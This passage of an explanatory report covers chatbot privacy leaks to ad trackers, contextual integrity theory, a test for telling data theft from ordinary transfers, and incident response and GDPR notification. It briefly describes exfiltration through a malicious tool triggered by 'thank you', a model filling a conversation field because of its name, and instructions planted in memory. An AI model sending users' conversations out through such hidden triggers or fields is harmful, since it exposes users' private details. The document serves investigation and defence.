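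The researchers used each chatbot by hand in May 2026, in a browser that recorded every outgoing request. They asked an ordinary question in one conversation and a more sensitive one in another, about something like anxiety or immigration status, then switched between the two conversations. They then searched the requests to trackers for the prompts, the titles and the account's email address. To find out which user action caused each leak, they retested nine of the general-purpose platforms in a modified browser that logs what each piece of code reads.

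Most of the leaks came from page titles. Chatbot websites typically give each conversation its own page, with a title that summarizes the user's question. Tracking code designed for shops and news sites routinely reads page titles, so on a chatbot's website it collects that summary. You.com put the prompt itself in the page's address, where trackers could read it. On two other platforms, Microsoft's Clarity, a tool that lets site owners replay visits, collected the text from the message box.

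For 15 of the 21 platforms, the same company received both the user's email address, sometimes in coded form, and the title or prompt. AI Lawyer, a legal assistant, sent Meta and ByteDance the email address and the title in the same request.

None of these trackers depended on a conversation ending. Six of the nine retested platforms leaked when the user submitted a prompt, and all nine leaked when the user opened an earlier conversation. So Dana's browser might send a tracker a request about her hospital bill a week later, when she reopens the chat to find her letter.

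The study could record only what left the browser, so it would have missed any conversations an operator forwarded from its own server. Each test conversation contained a single prompt, so a trigger set for a later turn would not have fired. The researchers also ran few sessions, tested from one location in the eastern United States, used only free accounts on websites, and accepted tracking wherever a site asked. The results might differ in Europe or for paying customers. Some of the leaks have since stopped because ChatGPT and Grok removed the trackers involved and TheLawGPT fixed its settings after the researchers contacted it.

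Bekos and colleagues think these tools collect conversations inadvertently. In several of the privacy policies they read, the operator said it did not sell data or share it for targeted advertising, and the policies that disclosed tracking described it in terms of page views and clicks. Users' questions can therefore reach advertising companies even if nobody planned to steal them, and an investigator who looks only for bad intentions will miss many of these transfers.

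### Privacy as the norms of a setting

Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, proposed that a transfer respects privacy if it follows the legitimate norms of the setting in which the person shared the information, regardless of anyone's intentions. A doctor can send a diagnosis to a specialist without violating the patient's privacy, but not to the patient's employer.

*Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) describes every transfer by five features: the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the condition under which it moves. This condition, called the "transmission principle", could be consent, confidentiality, a legal duty or a sale. Suppose Dana asks a chatbot to email her diagnosis to her insurer. Sending it to a data broker instead would violate her privacy, even though the other four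 features are the same.

People have confided in doctors for centuries but in chatbots for only a few years, so the norms for chatbots may still be unclear. Prégent (2025), in *Why you Should not use CI to Evaluate Socially Disruptive Technology*, argues that contextual integrity cannot assess technologies that severely disrupt the norms and values of a setting. The theory recommends comparing a new setting with a familiar one, and its supporters have compared search engines to public libraries. Diamantis, in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, expects that if courts adopted the theory, companies with more money and experience would benefit from the uncertainty by gradually winning the arguments about how to apply it.

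Nissenbaum accepts that many new practices have no good precedent, but argues that an evaluator can still describe the transfer by its five features, then ask whose interests it serves, which ethical and political values it affects, and whether it supports the purpose of the setting. For example, patients who fear their information will reach the wrong people may lie to their doctors or avoid them. Dana could likewise leave out her diagnosis and get worse advice about her appeal.

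This reply answers Prégent better than it answers Diamantis, because a company can argue about purposes too. But the disagreement matters less for theft than for privacy in general, because no plausible norm allows the supplier of a spelling tool to secretly collect a diagnosis. The norms are unsettled mainly for practices such as advertising and analytics by the operator itself, and an investigator can report those as disputed. Diamantis's worry is still a good reason for operators to write down the expected recipients and contents of each transfer before launch, and to have someone who doesn't profit from the transfer judge any exceptions.

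### Five questions for an investigator

| Question | Suggests an ordinary transfer | Suggests theft |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the data? | An organization with a known role in the user's task or in running the service | Someone nobody can identify, or a stranger's account on a familiar service |
| What did the operator tell the user? | Who would receive the data and what they would contain | Nothing, or something untrue |
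| Does the task need the transfer? | The chatbot can't do what the user asked without it | Everything would work just as well without it |
| How much of the conversation does it include? | Only the details that its purpose requires | The whole conversation, or a profile drawn from many turns |
| Does the tool's stated function explain it? | A reviewer could have predicted it from the description | The description doesn't account for it, or makes it depend on an unrelated phrase |

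The first question is who receives the data, because the answers to the other questions depend on it. ElevenLabs lets a business choose a different address for each agent, so the investigator has to check the address set for the agent that handled the conversation. The investigator should also ask the recipient whether it passes the data on.

Long terms of service are weak evidence that the user agreed. Nissenbaum (2011) argues in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* that notice and consent wrongly assume that people can understand everything relevant when they accept. A sentence on the chat screen that names the recipient is stronger evidence. Even then, the conversation may include details about someone else who never agreed to anything, such as the user's mother.

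One answer can outweigh the rest, so the investigator shouldn't add them up. If nobody can identify the recipient, or the tool's description is false, the investigator should treat the transfer as theft until someone gives a good explanation. If a legitimate recipient gets more data than it needs, the cause may be a mistake, but the operator should still stop sending the extra data and consider whether it has to report the disclosure. The user's details are exposed whether or not the transfer was deliberate, but intent matters when the operator decides whether to go to the police, and a hidden trigger is good evidence of it.

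### Three cases

Suppose a patient calls a clinic, describes some symptoms to its voice agent and books an appointment. After the call, the platform sends a summary to the clinic's own records. This is an ordinary transfer, even though it happens at the end and nobody asked for it. The patient chose to call the clinic, the clinic needs the information to prepare for the visit, and keeping records is a normal part of medical care.

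The clinic should still check what arrives with the summary. An ElevenLabs transcript message also contains the full conversation, and Smallest AI's includes every agent variable. Aircall offers separate events for basic call details and for callers' answers, and its *Log Voice Agent calls* advises businesses to consider what they need to store. The verdict could also change if the clinic forwarded the transcripts to an analytics company or used them for marketing. Marketing would change only how the data is used, which the five features don't cover. Nissenbaum is increasingly persuaded that the theory may need to add use as a sixth.

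The spelling tool is the one from the Trail of Bits demonstration, which received the whole conversation when "thank you" appeared. If Dana had asked it to check her appeal letter, it would have had good reason to receive the letter, including her name and diagnosis, but not her message about the declined card. The supplier is known, but Dana expected a spelling check, and neither the task nor the tool's stated function explains the amount of data sent. The "thank you" trigger makes an innocent explanation very unlikely, so this is theft.

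Without the trigger, the same tool would be harder to judge. A careless developer might add an input field for the conversation history hoping to improve the corrections, and Pearcy's experiment showed that a field's name alone can lead a model to fill it. The operator should block the tool either way, but should hear the developer's explanation before accusing anyone of theft.

The third case is a free chatbot whose terms permit the sale of conversations. Answering Dana's questions about her bill doesn't require selling her conversation, and the buyers get everything she wrote. The operator would pass a test based only on notice and consent. Under contextual integrity, selling her diagnosis conflicts with the norms of health care, where patients expect their information not to reach advertisers or employers. The operator could reply that a general chatbot is not a clinic, and the norms for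 general chatbots are unsettled.

If the terms are clear and the operator does only what they describe, "theft" is probably the wrong word, because the operator has not hidden the transfer. It is still a serious privacy problem, and whether it is legal depends on the law where Dana lives. The operator would deserve a harsher judgment if the chat screen promised confidentiality while the terms allowed the sale. An employer that doesn't want its staff's conversations sold can block the chatbot without deciding whether the transfer is theft.

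### What to do after finding a theft

The operator should first copy the logs, tool descriptions, software versions and saved memories, and pause any automatic deletion. OpenAI keeps responses for only 30 days by default, and ElevenLabs' call records can include a scheduled time for deleting the transcript. If data is still leaving, however, the operator should stop that first, even if doing so loses some evidence.

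Investigators next decode and reassemble the requests to recover the payload, which is the data being sent, and compare it with the conversation. If they can't read the payload, they can learn little from its size, because a useful profile can be very short.

The operator should treat the whole session as exposed unless the full contents of every request, including those made after the user left, show otherwise. Any earlier message could have gone into a request that the log missed. Suppose the log shows a request with only a user's name and town, but recording stopped when she closed the window. The operator can't rule out a later request containing the diagnosis she mentioned earlier. If the chatbot could also read its memory of older conversations, details from those may have been sent too.

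Other users may have had data stolen in the same way. The operator should search every session that used the same tool, model or recipient, starting from the date the suspect version first ran, because a live detector may have missed the earliest thefts. ElevenLabs' call records identify the agent, its version and the conversation, so a business could list every call a given version handled.

To revoke access, the operator disconnects the tool, cancels its keys and logins, and deletes any instructions planted in memory. The operator should also remove copies of the tool from its own machines, since an installed copy can keep working after the package disappears from its public library, as postmark-mcp did. If the fault is in the model, the operator has to replace it.

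The operator then tells the affected users what may have been taken, when, and what they can do about it. The message shouldn't come through the compromised chatbot. The operator could warn Dana, for example, that a caller who knows about her scan and declined card isn't necessarily from the hospital.

### Notification under the GDPR

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), makes some of these steps legal duties. These duties fall mainly on the controller, the organization that decides why and how to use personal data, rather than on a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. In the clinic example, the clinic would normally be the controller and the voice platform a processor.

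*Article 33 Notification of a personal data breach to the supervisory authority* (2016) requires a controller to notify the data protection authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. A notification made after 72 hours must give reasons for the delay. A processor must notify the controller without undue delay, but the article sets no fixed number of hours.

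The notification must contain at least:

- the nature of the breach, including where possible the kinds and approximate numbers of people and records affected
- a contact point for more information
- the likely consequences
- the measures the controller has taken or proposes to take.

The controller may supply this information in phases if it can't provide everything at once. This is useful in cases of delayed theft, because finding all the affected sessions could easily take more than three days. The controller must also document every breach, including its effects and the remedy, so that the authority can check compliance.

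Under Article 34, the controller must also tell the people affected, without undue delay and in plain language, if the breach is likely to put their rights and freedoms at high risk. The message must give a contact point, the likely consequences of the breach and the measures taken. Leaking Dana's name, employer and diagnosis together would very likely create a high risk.

There are three exceptions. The first applies if protection such as encryption makes the data unintelligible to anyone without authorization. Neither Base64 nor an encrypted connection to the thief's server qualifies, because the thief can still read the data. The second applies if later measures make the high risk no longer likely to materialize. The third applies if contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort, but the controller must then make a public announcement or do something equally effective. If the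 controller doesn't tell people, the authority can order it to.

According to a commentary on Article 33 of the GDPR, a breach can be an accidental loss of personal data as well as a security failure that leads to its unauthorized disclosure. The spelling tool's theft clearly counts as a breach. A tracker that the operator installed is harder to classify because nobody broke in, though other parts of the GDPR may still forbid the transfer.

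The European Commission has proposed extending the 72-hour notification deadline to 96 hours and focusing notification on higher-risk breaches, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline* reports that the proposal was still awaiting a committee decision after amendments in July 2026, and that the 72-hour rule still applied.
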